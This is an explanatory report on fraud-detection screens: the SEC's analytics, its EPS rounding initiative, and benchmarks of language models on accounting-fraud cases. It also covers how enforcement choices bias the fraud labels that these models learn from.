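Topics are not much help in explaining a flag, because their relationship to misreporting changes over time. In the training data for 10 of the 12 test periods, a topic about rising income was linked to the SEC's Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases (AAERs), but more discussion of it went with more misreporting in only six of those 10. The list of flagged companies is also still long. Richard Crowley, one of the researchers, gave the jewelry company Zales as an example in a Singapore Management University article. Zales scored higher than 97% of US public companies every year from 2005 to 2009.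 With about 2,600 companies a year in the researchers' sample, nearly 80 would score that high.

### The SEC's model for investment advisers

The SEC has also combined topics with the results of its own inspections. Bauguess described a model for investment advisers, the firms that manage clients' money, which works in two stages:

1. Unsupervised algorithms, which need no labeled examples, look for unusual filings. They measure topics, and they measure tone by counting financial terms with negative connotations.
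2. A supervised algorithm takes these measures together with the outcomes of past examinations, and learns to predict which advisers present particular risks.

In back-tests, which apply a model to past data, the algorithms were "five times better than random" at identifying language that could merit a referral to enforcement. Bauguess didn't give the rate for a random choice, so the share of flagged filings that deserved a referral could be 5% or 50%, depending on whether 1% or 10% of all filings did. He also didn't say whether the test avoided the problems with dates and repeated cases that inflated the academic results.

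The result covers advisers' regulatory filings, not company accounts, and advisers may be easier to screen. When examiners visit an adviser and find nothing wrong, the SEC gains an example that someone has checked, whereas nobody has checked the companies labeled as non-fraud in an AAER dataset. Regular inspections of AI-run firms could also supply checked examples, but inspectors would have to visit some low-risk firms, or the model would learn only about firms that already looked suspicious.

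Staff still had to investigate the high scores, but Bauguess could imagine a system that would gather the data, assess whether there was a possible violation of securities law, and write a report explaining the grounds for suspicion for staff to check. He expected such a system sooner than he would have two years earlier. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary prose, can now write such a report.

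### Language models on real fraud cases

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *AuditFraudBench*, tested eight language models on three tasks, using filings from 84 companies that had been the subject of AAERs. In the first, the models had to decide whether management's explanation of a company's results was right, given the original and corrected figures. In the second, they had to decide whether a passage from the original filing was misleading, given only that passage. In the third, they had to classify a description of the misconduct as one of five kinds of fraud.

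These are the shares of correct answers, next to what a program would score by always giving the most common answer:

| Task | Cases | GPT-5.5 | Best model | Always the most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge management's explanation | 34 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spot a misleading passage | 294 | 4.1% | 24.5% | 100% |
| Name the kind of fraud | 295 | 52.2% | 52.2% | 37% |

The perfect scores on the explanation task mean little, since every explanation in it was misleading. Every passage in the second task was also misleading, so that test can't measure false alarms. The best model on the second task, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, may have been better at detecting deception or just more likely to label any passage misleading.

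GPT-5.5 scored only 4.1% (12 of 294 passages), but many of the passages didn't contain the evidence a reader would need. One came from the newspaper company Tribune, which reported that its revenue had risen 2% in 2002 but left out that two of its newspapers were inflating their circulation. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, classified the passage as not misleading, and a human expert who saw only that passage might well have done the same.

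The models also made mistakes that an expert might avoid. GPT-5.5 cleared a passage in which MQ Associates acknowledged that its number of centers had grown more slowly than the market. It treated this admission as a sign of balanced disclosure, although MQ had overstated its revenue and the amount it expected to collect on its bills. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 checked for false statements but not for omissions. This is a serious weakness if Hoberg and Lewis are right that misreporting companies leave out details.

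A better test would give the model the whole filing, including footnotes, along with the company's filings from earlier years, and would include honest companies in a realistic proportion. The model might then detect that Halden no longer explains where its growth comes from. Developers have since released stronger models, but there seem to be no published results for them on the original test.

### Answer keys made from text

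The 95% F1 score that Liu and Chen report for their language model VERA-8B is for finding problems that companies had disclosed. They held out 310 of their 1,960 filings for the final test. The comparison with other models is also less impressive than it looks, because the test required a strict computer-readable format and counted malformed answers as failures. Four of the five rival models produced a valid answer less than a quarter of the time, so their low scores mostly reflect formatting errors.

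The fifth model compared with VERA-8B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, always used the right format and had an F1 score of 66%. It was usually right when it flagged a filing, but it missed almost half of the risky ones. VERA-8B missed only three of about 94. Unlike DeepSeek-V4-Pro, VERA-8B had trained on examples labeled under the same rulebook that determined the correct answers in the test, so the gap partly measures how well it learned that rulebook.

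The system's most practical feature may be how it divides work with people. It decided 258 of the 310 filings on its own, with an error rate of about 2%, and sent the other 52 to a reviewer. Liu and Chen also set a statistical standard for certifying that the system would rarely accept a false finding. The system did not meet that standard, so they issued no certificate.

*Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation* (Jadhav, Vaishampayan and colleagues, July 2026) used language models to create reference labels rather than to find suspicious companies. The researchers collected 11,460 sets of accounts, with the auditors' reports, from 2,292 listed Indian companies for 2010 to 2014. Two language models looked for sentences containing critical remarks by the auditors. If both agreed on at least two such sentences, the researchers labeled the accounts as containing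 misinformation.

The detection itself used only numbers. One approach used a regression to predict a figure, such as current liabilities relative to total assets, from the rest of the accounts. The researchers then flagged the 20 companies with the largest prediction errors each year, much as the Jones method treats unexplained accruals as suspicious. The best of 20 regression models had an average precision of 83%, compared with 56% for the best general outlier-detection method.

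These figures are far above the 2.5% to 4.5% for RUSBoost, but the labels are much more common than AAERs. About a fifth of the accounts had a label, and a flag also counted as correct if the label appeared the following year, so a random list would have been right at least a fifth of the time. The auditors' remarks included warnings that a company couldn't meet its obligations. Such companies often have unusual liabilities, so the model may have been finding companies in financial trouble rather than ones with false accounts.

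### When the training text contains the answer

If a fraud came to light before the cutoff date of a language model's training text, that text may include news reports about the fraud, the corrected accounts and the AAER. A model that flags Enron's accounts for 2000 may therefore be drawing on what journalists wrote in 2001, a problem researchers call contamination.

A language model's earlier training can leak information about later events, much like the leaks in numerical models, but the usual precautions don't prevent it. Liu and Chen split their filings by company and kept later documents out of the input, but they built VERA-8B on Llama 3.1, a general model that had already been trained before they began.

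Contamination probably didn't raise the scores above by much. The correct answers for VERA-8B depend on passages in the filing, so knowing about a later scandal would rarely help. The case studies in AuditFraudBench date from 2002 and 2003, long before GPT-5.5's training ended, yet GPT-5.5 flagged only 12 passages. Contamination is a greater danger in what would be the most informative kind of test, where a model gets whole filings and has to separate known frauds from honest companies. Neither team reports a test for contamination, though several exist.

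A researcher can give a language model only a company's name and a year and ask how likely fraud is. If the model does nearly as well as it does with the filing, the filing adds little. Zavitsanos and colleagues ran a similar test by training a model on company names alone.

To test whether the score depends on the model's memory, the researcher can hide names and dates. This means replacing "Halden Pump Services" with "the company", removing the names of managers, places and products, and shifting the years. Exact figures can also identify a company, so the researcher can multiply every amount by the same random number, which leaves the ratios unchanged. If the score falls, some of it probably came from memory. But hiding the year also hides whether there was a recession, so part of the fall may come from losing information that an investigator would legitimately use.

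The cleanest method is to test a model only on frauds that came to light after its training text ended. The relevant date is the first public sign of trouble, not the AAER. Such cases are scarce. Cornerstone Research counted only 10 new accounting and auditing actions for 2025. If a model caught five out of 10 frauds, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Collecting more cases takes years, and the model is out of date by then.

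Researchers could get around the shortage by testing an old model, or by training a new one only on text from before a chosen date. Either approach would test that model fairly, but researchers might learn little from it about the latest models.

Contamination is less of a concern for AI-run firms, since a model's training data contains no past scandals about them. Unlike RUSBoost, a language model can also be used without hundreds of labeled cases. But without any known cases, nobody can measure how many problems it misses.

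### Why a good explanation doesn't make a flag right

Language models give reasons for their flags, which may answer the complaint that machine learning leaves investigators with nothing specific to check, but the reasons can be wrong even when the flag is right. In one AuditFraudBench passage, Premier Financial Bancorp reported total assets of about $62 million, loans of $332 million and deposits of $455 million. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash both flagged the passage because a bank's loans can't exceed its total assets. That objection is sensible, but the actual fraud was that managers recorded fictitious loans and hid losses on real ones. Liu and colleagues suspect the models might have cleared the passage if the figures had been consistent.

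Automatic grading doesn't reliably catch explanations that miss the accounting error. Liu and colleagues scored explanations partly by how many words they shared with the correct one. GPT-5.5's explanation about MQ Associates never mentioned the error, but it got a fairly high score, 0.43, because it shared terms such as "net income" and "restated" with the correct explanation.

Jadhav and colleagues had similar trouble with explanations from numerical methods. They checked whether each method picked out the accounts that the auditor had criticised. The best method had an average F1 score of only 0.24 across seven companies. Even this overstates how well the methods did, because the researchers left out companies for which no method had named a correct account.

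Exact quotations make a model's findings easier to check, because a reviewer can go straight to the passage. VERA-8B has to support each finding with a phrase from the filing, and a program checks that the phrase is there and meets the rulebook's conditions. 3% of its claims failed this check, compared with 16% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But a model can quote a filing accurately and draw the wrong conclusion. If Halden reports that "customers are taking longer to pay", a model could flag the sentence as a sign of invented sales when the real reason is that hospitals pay slowly.

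A researcher can test an explanation by changing the detail it relies on. For Premier, the researcher could correct the total assets and ask the model again. If the flag disappears, the model was relying on the arithmetic and had not found the hidden loan losses. The researcher can also mix explanations of flags on honest companies with explanations of flags on real frauds, and see whether experienced accountants can tell them apart. If they can't, the explanation shouldn't make an investigator more confident in the flag. It may still suggest what to request first, such as Halden's contract with the hospital and the bank records of its payments.

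## How does the SEC use screens to choose its cases?

The SEC does not seem to have published how many of its accounting cases began with a screen. Its officials' statements suggest that most leads come from people. Employees and investors send tips, companies restate their accounts, journalists and short sellers publish allegations, and other parts of the agency pass on what they notice. Ceresney told company directors in January 2016 that the Division of Enforcement had historically been "reactive", starting from a restatement or other public disclosure. By then it was trying to detect misconduct before it became public.

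### From a lead to a charge

Data analysis can supply the lead in a case, but staff still have to do everything that follows. Suppose an SEC dashboard shows that Halden's unpaid customer bills are far above those of other repair companies. If the matter goes all the way, it runs roughly like this:

1. An accountant in Enforcement reads Halden's filings and looks for an innocent explanation, such as a new customer that pays slowly.
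2. If none turns up, staff open an inquiry and ask Halden to provide documents voluntarily.
3. With a formal order of investigation, staff can issue subpoenas for invoices, emails and bank records, and question Halden's managers under oath.
4. Staff usually send Halden a Wells notice, which sets out the charges they intend to recommend and gives the company a chance to answer.
5. The SEC's commissioners vote on whether to bring the case or accept a settlement.

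Most leads the SEC receives don't result in an enforcement action. In fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, the agency received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals, nearly 19% more than the year before, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026) reports that the SEC filed 456 enforcement actions that year, of which 303 were standalone cases rather than follow-ups to earlier ones. The SEC also reported closing 1,095 matters without bringing an action, the first time it had disclosed that number.

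So staff closed between three and four matters for every standalone action they filed. This is only a rough success rate, because one investigation can produce several actions and many take years. Some closures may also reflect a change in the agency's priorities rather than weak evidence. Still, most matters that staff thought worth opening ended without a case, which is useful context for judging the precision of fraud screens.

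According to Ceresney, whistleblowers classed about 18% of their tips in fiscal 2015 as corporate financial and disclosure matters. If a similar share of all the tips the SEC receives today concerned these matters, staff would have nearly 10,000 such tips a year to sort. Checking them against companies' figures could easily be a bigger job for a screen than finding companies that nobody has complained about.

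The SEC's own checks on how it handles tips are fairly loose. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined them in *Updating Assessments of Staff Procedures Could Improve Key Agency Operations* (2026). The Division of Enforcement generates a weekly report on the age of its tips and emails the staff responsible for those that keep reappearing. But the division's test of this safeguard didn't specify what would count as a failure. Another safeguard generally requires a plan for each ongoing investigation. The division's evaluator found no uploaded plan in 41 of 45 investigations, accepted other notes instead, and concluded that the safeguard worked. These record-keeping weaknesses don't show that staff ignored good tips, but they make it harder to learn afterwards which leads were worth following.

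### A team for cases nobody had reported

After the 2008 financial crisis, the SEC's Enforcement Division concentrated on the complex financial products that had caused huge losses. Mary Jo White, who became chair of the SEC in April 2013, wanted to return to company accounts, and that July the agency announced a Financial Reporting and Audit Task Force. David Woodcock, then head of the SEC's Fort Worth office, created and chaired it, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The SEC said the task force was meant to improve the "detection and prosecution" of accounting fraud, as quoted in Jenner & Block's *Announcement of Enforcement Results and Appointment of New Enforcement Director Provide Roadmap*.

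By 2016 the task force had grown into the Financial Reporting and Audit Group, known inside the agency as the FRAud Group. Ceresney said it focused on "identifying cases that we otherwise would not find". It was also supposed to develop new resources and a method for proactively finding accounting and audit problems.

That first aim is hard for a screen to meet. If a screen flags Halden in March and Halden restates its accounts in May, the prediction is correct but gives the SEC only a two-month head start. None of the academic tests measures this head start, and they count a fraud as a hit whether or not a whistleblower had already reported it.

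The SEC also had a practical reason to look for new sources of leads, because it could find fewer through restatements. Ceresney said restatements had fallen from a peak of 1,842 in 2006 to 761 in 2009, and had since stayed at about 800 to 850 a year. He took this as a sign that accounts had improved, and credited the tighter rules that followed the scandals of the early 2000s. It could also mean that fewer companies were admitting mistakes.

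SEC actions over company reporting and disclosure rose from 53 in fiscal 2013 to 114 in fiscal 2015, excluding follow-on proceedings. But White had changed several things at once. Every SEC office opened important accounting cases, and the division put its more than 100 accountants to work on them. Ceresney described the group and the CIRA dashboards as part of the early-detection effort but did not attribute any number of cases to either. The increase could have come almost entirely from assigning more people to ordinary leads.

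### The EPS Initiative

The clearest success for data analysis came from Enforcement's EPS Initiative, which looked for companies that adjusted their books to reach a target for earnings per share (EPS), which is profit divided by the number of shares. This search was much narrower than a general search for suspicious accounts. Stock analysts forecast each company's quarterly EPS, and if a company misses the average forecast by a cent, its share price may fall.

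Companies report EPS to the nearest cent, so a small change in profit can raise the reported figure by a full cent. Suppose Halden has grown, and earns $248,800 in a quarter on 2 million shares. That comes to 12.44 cents a share, which rounds to 12. If analysts expect 13 cents, Halden has missed their forecast. But 12.5 cents rounds up to 13, so Halden needs a profit of only $250,000 to meet it. Its managers can add the missing $1,200, less than half a percent of profit, by slightly lowering their estimate of how many customers won't pay.

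If Halden had earned 12.1 cents a share, it would have needed another $8,000, which is harder to find and harder to justify to an auditor. The temptation is therefore greatest when the tenths-of-a-cent digit is a 4. In honest accounts, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear in that position about a tenth of the time. If some companies nudge their 4s up to 5s, there will be too few 4s. Companies publish only the rounded figure, but an outsider can check this by calculating the unrounded one from the profit and number of shares in their filings.

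Nadya Malenko, Joseph Grundfest and Yao Shen found this shortage of 4s in US company accounts and called it "quadrophobia" in a 2023 study of the same name, an earlier version of which had circulated since 2009. Companies with a history of avoiding 4s were also more likely to restate their accounts later, and to face SEC enforcement actions and shareholder lawsuits. These links matter because the missing 4s alone prove only that some companies manage their earnings, which they might do by using discretion that the rules allow or by buying back a few shares.

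The pattern is much easier to see in thousands of companies than in one. Over ten years, an honest company reports 40 quarters and should have a 4 in about four of them. The chance that it has none is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5%, so among 5,000 honest companies, about 74 would have no 4s by luck. An investigator would therefore want a second sign, such as the company repeatedly beating forecasts by exactly a cent.

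The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2018 that the SEC was asking companies whether they had rounded up their earnings. In September 2020 the agency announced the first two cases from the initiative, against the carpet maker Interface and the bank Fulton Financial. At least three more followed:

| Company | Charged | What the SEC found | Company's penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interface | 2020 | unsupported adjustments to bonuses and stock-based pay, among other items | $5 million |
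| Fulton Financial | 2020 | an allowance that didn't follow the bank's stated method | $1.5 million |
| Healthcare Services Group | 2021 | late recording of the cost of settling lawsuits | $6 million |
| Rollins | 2022 | unsupported cuts to reserves | $8 million |
| Gentex | 2023 | an unsupported cut to the amount set aside for bonuses | $4 million |

The Interface case shows how much evidence the SEC needs beyond a screen's flag. According to the SEC's press release (2020), the company made manual adjustments that broke accounting rules in several quarters of 2015 and 2016, often when its internal forecasts showed that it would probably miss analysts' estimates. The controller directed the entries, and the finance chief was responsible for some of them. Both men paid penalties and accepted suspensions from practising as accountants before the SEC. A screen could have detected that Interface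 met analysts' estimates suspiciously often, but the SEC connected the adjustments to a motive through the internal forecasts and the entries, which a screen could not have accessed.

Many screens would miss the way Fulton in effect saved some profit for a bad quarter. The bank owned rights to collect fees for handling mortgage payments, and in two quarters when it was on course to meet its forecasts, it recorded an allowance for a fall in the value of those rights. The allowance lowered its profit and did not follow the method described in its filings. In mid-2017 Fulton reversed it, which added a cent to EPS in a quarter when the bank would otherwise have fallen short. A model that looks for unusually high accruals would not flag the first two quarters, because the accrual lowered profit. The academic models use annual figures, so they can't detect profit that moves between quarters of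 the same year.

These were modest cases. The SEC found that Interface and its controller had violated certain antifraud provisions, but Fulton's violations concerned reporting, record-keeping and internal controls. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. Interface's conduct was four or five years old, so if analytics found it early, the rest of the process was slow.

### What the SEC credits to analytics

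In its release, the SEC credits the first two cases to "risk-based data analytics" and thanks two employees of Enforcement's Office of Investigative and Market Analytics. It doesn't mention rounding or explain what the analytics measure. The link to the study of missing 4s is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one given the earlier press report. The SEC could have used a simpler test, such as counting how often a company met its forecast exactly or beat it by a cent, and might have found the same companies.

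It also left out how many companies the analytics flagged and how many of those had done nothing wrong. Five cases would be impressive from a list of 20 companies but poor from a list of 500. It is unclear whether a whistleblower had already reported any of the five.

Even so, this kind of screen might work better than a general one because it tests for a specific act with an obvious motive, so investigators know which quarters to examine and what sort of entry to look for. It also needs no labeled examples of fraud, because the expected frequency of each digit comes from arithmetic. A similar test might work on AI-run firms. If the owners give an AI system a numerical target, results that cluster just above the target and rarely fall just below it would be worth investigating, whatever the system's reason for producing them.

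Managers who know about the test can easily avoid it. For example, Halden could leave an occasional 4 in a quarter when it can meet the forecast without changing the digit.

### How the SEC picks filings to review

A company is far more likely to hear from the Division of Corporation Finance, which reviews filings, than from Enforcement. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the SEC to review every reporting company at least once every three years. Reviewers can also select companies that seem risky for additional reviews, which they call elective reviews. If they have concerns, they send the company a comment letter asking it to explain or improve its disclosures.

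Just under 300 people review the filings of more than 7,400 companies. The law requires a review of each company at least once every three years, or about 2,500 reviews a year. The division completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports in fiscal 2023 and 2024, or about 3,350 a year, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance’s Disclosure Review Program* (2025). That is very roughly 900 a year more than the legal minimum, and a good screen could direct these extra reviews to the riskiest companies.

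Sarbanes-Oxley lists six factors that the SEC has to consider in choosing them:

- a material restatement of the company's results
- a share price much more volatile than those of other companies
- a very large market value
- for emerging companies, unusual ratios of share price to earnings
- operations that significantly affect an important part of the economy
- anything else the SEC considers relevant

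The Inspector General, the SEC's internal watchdog, found that the division's guidance on these factors had been in draft since May 2017 and covered only market value. For the other five factors, it neither provided data nor specified which data to use. It didn't define "significant volatility", for example. Reviewers did consider some of the other factors in some reviews, but the evidence was inconsistent. The division's leaders replied that the managers who choose companies have long experience judging risk.

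That may well be true, but nobody can check it from the records. Staff in only one of the nine industry offices consistently wrote down why they had selected a company for an elective review. The auditors' main sample was only 43 annual report reviews, picked by judgment, so it can't give a precise rate. A staff survey also suggests gaps in documentation, though only 109 of 274 people answered it. About 68% knew why they had chosen to review companies more often than the law required. Nearly 30% said that nobody documented these decisions, or that they didn't know whether anybody did.

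These findings are surprising because the SEC had designed the Accounting Quality Model mainly for this division. More than a decade after Lewis described the model, the division's written guidance did not tell reviewers to use it, its successor or any other specific data source for most of the required factors. Individual reviewers may still consult the agency's dashboards. But when the auditors asked which tasks software could take over, staff suggested gathering and presenting financial ratios. CIRA did this, so either some reviewers didn't have the tool or it didn't suit their work.

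The division keeps its full selection criteria secret so that companies can't plan around them. This is sensible, but it keeps outsiders from knowing whether a selection came from a careful risk model or an experienced manager's hunch. If the internal records also omit the reasons, the SEC can't tell which of the two works better.

The SEC could also have used the missing records to train a machine learning model. It trained its model for investment advisers on the results of past examinations, including those that found nothing wrong. Corporation Finance could build a similar dataset from its own reviews. It reviews thousands of companies a year, many of them only because nearly three years have passed since their last review, so the results would cover ordinary companies as well as suspicious ones. Disclosure reviews rarely uncover frauds such as invented customers, so the data would be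 better for training a model to find poor disclosure than to find fraud.

GAO looked at a later stage, the supervision of the reviews. Corporation Finance's own risk assessment for fiscal 2024 named staff failing to follow review procedures as one of its highest risks. Improper reviews could miss serious violations, yet the division had no documented control requiring supervisors to check how staff carried them out. A second person looks at most reviews, but that person was a supervisor in only about 40% of them. Officials told GAO that examining every record would be impractical for supervisors, since each accountant reviewed an average of 35 annual reports that year. GAO suggested that supervisors check a sample or concentrate on high-risk reviews. The SEC agreed with the recommendations.

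Plans to automate parts of this work have moved slowly. In December 2022 a contractor recommended machine learning and artificial intelligence for three tasks: assigning filings to staff, screening registration statements from repeat issuers, and documenting reviews of annual reports. It did not recommend them for choosing which annual reports to review. By June 2025 the division had taken some steps but was still considering many of the recommendations. In the Inspector General's survey, only 22% of respondents believed that software could handle any part of the filing process, although many of them suggested tasks for it. The division's management agreed to finish its guidance on all six risk factors by November 2025 and to require written reasons for elective reviews by February 2026.

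### Fewer people and a new office

The SEC now has fewer people to follow up on flags from its screens. Enforcement has lost hundreds of employees over two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. Corporation Finance's review program had lost about 10% of its staff by August 2025, and more than a third of those working there at the start of that year were eligible for ordinary or early retirement.

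The SEC has also brought fewer enforcement actions. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) lists 583 in fiscal 2024, 456 in fiscal 2025 and 348 in fiscal 2026, a drop of 40% in two years. The SEC (2026) classifies 235 of the 348 as standalone actions and the other 113 as follow-on proceedings, which seek to bar or suspend people after a conviction, injunction or similar order.

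King & Spalding's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts company reporting, audit and accounting matters at 10% of all actions in fiscal 2025, or about 46. Cornerstone Research counted only 10 for calendar 2025, but it may have used a narrower definition. Fiscal 2025 also includes the last months of 2024, when the agency was hurrying to bring cases before the presidential inauguration. Both counts are well below the 114 that Ceresney reported for 2015.

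Woodcock, who set up the accounting task force in 2013, returned as director of Enforcement in May 2026. On November 10 he gave the annual A.A. Sommer Lecture at Fordham Law School, a few hours after the SEC published its results. According to WilmerHale, the SEC in its release and Woodcock in his lecture both rejected case counts and penalties as the measure of success, and Woodcock named financial reporting misconduct among his priorities. Leaders of an agency with falling numbers have an obvious reason to prefer other measures, but their view is also reasonable, since a division could raise its count by bringing easy cases. It is impossible to tell from the public figures how much of the decline comes from lost staff and how much from a deliberate choice of fewer, more serious cases.

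Enforcement also revived the idea of a specialist accounting team in August 2026, when it created a Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit to pursue accounting fraud and other misconduct in accounting and auditing (Cohn 2026, *SEC creates accounting unit in Enforcement*). *SEC has a new accounting enforcement unit. What should you do?* (Chambers 2026) describes a team of attorneys and accountants who are to spot where aggressive judgment becomes misleading disclosure. Screens are weakest at that boundary. The unit will need people who can read the documents behind the accounts, and the SEC reports that Enforcement hired accountants, technologists and data specialists during the year.

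The agency also has a new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's current term for artificial intelligence in general, and President Trump said in November that the SEC plans to make the term mandatory (Bramwell, 2026, *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term*). The law firm WilmerHale has told its clients that it expects the office to spot anomalies earlier and review documents faster, so that companies receive more frequent and more targeted requests with shorter deadlines. That forecast may prove wrong, since lawyers also prepared their clients for RoboCop, which turned out to be a prototype.

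The public evidence for the SEC's various tools differs a great deal:

| Tool or plan | Evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filer Profile and two other filing-analysis tools | The SEC described them to Congress in 2026 | available to staff |
| EPS Initiative analytics | The SEC credited them when it announced the first cases | used, but the method is secret |
| CIRA dashboards | Officials described them in 2015 and 2016 | unclear since 2017 |
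| Machine learning for handling filing reviews | A contractor proposed it in 2022 | many proposals still under consideration in June 2025 |
| Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics | WilmerHale expects faster detection and document review | new, with no known published results |

If the new office does speed up document review, that could help more than a better ranking of companies. Halving the time it takes to check Halden does as much to justify following a flag as doubling the screen's precision, which academics have struggled to do for years. Speeding up only the screen would leave a smaller staff with more companies to check.

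Less frequent reporting would weaken some screens. In September 2025 Trump called for companies to report every six months instead of every quarter, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the agency would take up the idea. The change would barely affect models trained on annual accounts, but the EPS Initiative depends on quarterly figures. With half-yearly reports, ten years would yield 20 figures per company instead of 40, and the chance that an honest company has no 4s in that time would rise from about 1.5% to 12%. Among 5,000 honest companies, about 600 would have none, instead of 74. But managers would also have half as many forecasts to meet, so there might be less manipulation of this kind to find.

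## How do enforcement and company behaviour distort what the models learn?

The SEC's choice of cases determines the labels that academic fraud screens learn from. A company's accounts get the label 1 only if the company misreports, somebody notices, and the SEC thinks the case worth pursuing as far as an AAER. In symbols:

P(AAER) = P(misreports) × P(noticed, if it misreports) × P(pursued, if noticed)

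An investigator wants companies ranked by the first factor, but a model trained on AAERs estimates the product of all three.

Suppose there are 1,000 large companies and 1,000 small ones, and 5% of each group misreport. Analysts and journalists follow the large companies closely, so someone notices 60% of their misreporting but only 20% of the small companies'. The SEC also prefers cases with many victims, so it pursues 60% of the large-company cases it hears about and 40% of the small-company ones.

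| | Large companies | Small companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misreport | 50 | 50 |
| Someone notices | 30 | 10 |
| The SEC publishes an AAER | 18 | 4 |
| Share with a fraud label | 1.8% | 0.4% |

A model trained on these labels would rate large companies 4.5 times as risky as small ones, although both groups misreport equally often. Even if small companies misreported twice as often as large ones, they would have only eight labels to the large companies' 18, and the model would still rate large companies as riskier.

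Testing the model on later years wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the test labels have the same bias. In this example, a screen that sorted companies only by size would have an AUC of 0.66 when tested against AAERs, about as good as the logistic regression in Bao and colleagues' comparison. The size screen's AUC would be only 0.5 when tested against actual misreporting.

### How much misreporting stays hidden

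About 4% of companies on the two main US stock exchanges restate their earnings each year. *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?* (Zakolyukina, 2018) points out that this rate is consistent with 4% of companies misstating their earnings and all of them getting caught, but also with every company misstating its earnings and only 4% getting caught.

To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers need an event that changed the chance of detection without changing the amount of fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron and about a fifth of large listed US companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems, and journalists and short sellers were looking too. The study counts only frauds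 that began before the end of November 2001, because nobody could have expected this scrutiny before then.

Suppose such frauds later came to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies. If both groups had been equally dishonest and the scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, the true rate was 3% in both groups, and a fraud at another company had a one in three chance of being caught. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the true rate was higher and the chance of being caught was lower, so the method gives an upper limit on the detection rate.

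The actual estimates were 29% for frauds that auditors exposed, 34% for restatements, 47% for securities fraud in general and 52% for AAERs. Dyck and colleagues take 33% as their best estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They calculate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. This figure covers alleged frauds that companies settled out of court, and some involved no false accounts.

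The result depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. However, four of the measures include only misconduct that came to light, and the other four come from fraud screens. Nervous new auditors may also have treated some aggressive but defensible estimates as errors. That would make normal detection look worse than it was, while the increased scrutiny of all companies after Enron would make it look better.

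Some of a screen's apparent false alarms are frauds the SEC hasn't caught, but probably too few to make the screens accurate. After Walker's correction, 2.5% of the companies in RUSBoost's top 1% were known frauds. If the SEC catches 52% of such frauds, and the hidden ones are ranked similarly to the known ones, the true figure would be about 5%. Even if the SEC catches only a quarter, nine in ten flagged companies would be honest.

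### What draws the SEC's attention

The SEC doesn't announce most of its investigations. Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues (2019), in *Undisclosed SEC Investigations*, used freedom of information requests to get a list of 12,861 formal investigations that the agency closed between 2000 and August 2017. After removing insider trading and similar cases, they matched 3,948 of the rest to companies on the main US exchanges.

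In an average year, 10% of listed companies were under SEC investigation, but enforcement actions typically cover less than 1% of firm-years. The comparison is rough, because the average investigation lasts about three years and many don't concern accounts. Still, the "honest" examples in the training data must include many companies that the SEC suspected of something but never charged. Some were innocent, and for others the SEC may have lacked evidence or time. The researchers couldn't separate these groups because the SEC declined to give them the outcomes of the investigations.

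Large companies attract more investigations. The largest tenth of companies accounted for 20% of the firm-years under investigation and the smallest tenth for 6%. Large companies might misreport more, but Dyck and colleagues' data suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Among companies with more than $750 million in assets, the bigger ones were more likely to have an AAER but no more likely to restate their accounts. Either the SEC prefers bigger targets or bigger companies commit more serious violations.

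Holzman, Marshall and Schmidt (2024), in *When are firms on the hot seat?*, studied what leads the SEC to open a formal investigation. Marshall summarises the findings in a video for Leeds School of Business, *Who Gets Investigated?* (2026). The SEC was more likely to investigate:

- companies with signs of possible violations, such as pressure to beat earnings forecasts, complex activities or exposure to new rules
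- companies that analysts, journalists or litigators had already criticised
- companies with a public trigger event, such as a restatement, a lawsuit, a late filing or an executive's departure

Investigations that followed outside criticism were less likely to end in charges. Marshall suggests that the SEC opens some of them to avoid looking negligent. Consistent with this, SEC attorneys' promotions were linked to how many investigations they opened, while outcomes made little difference.

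If publicity leads the SEC to investigate an honest company, the investigation usually ends without an AAER and the company keeps its correct label of 0. But later stages can't add a fraud to the labels if the SEC never looked into it, so frauds at companies that nobody writes about will still be missing.

Labels also depend on how busy the local SEC office was. Bonsall, Holzman and Miller (2019) found in *Wearing Out the Watchdog* that offices with a large backlog were less likely to open an investigation after common trigger events. They were especially reluctant to take on costly cases, such as those involving complex restatements or larger companies. If Halden invented the same customer in two years, its accounts might be labelled 1 in the year the office was quiet and 0 in the year it was busy.

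Politics may also affect enforcement. Heese (2014), in *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement*, found that companies with many workers relative to their size were less likely to face SEC enforcement, and suggests that this is because the government wants to protect jobs. Alternatively, labour-intensive companies might misreport less. If Heese is right, a model could learn to treat a large workforce as a sign of honesty, and would then rate an AI-run firm with few employees as riskier for no good reason.

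Some labels come from earlier screening. According to *The road not taken*, AAERs are the combined result of two SEC divisions with different priorities. Corporation Finance looks mainly for symptoms in the filings and refers cases to Enforcement, which looks for harder evidence. A model trained on AAERs may partly learn which accounts have looked suspicious to Corporation Finance's reviewers.

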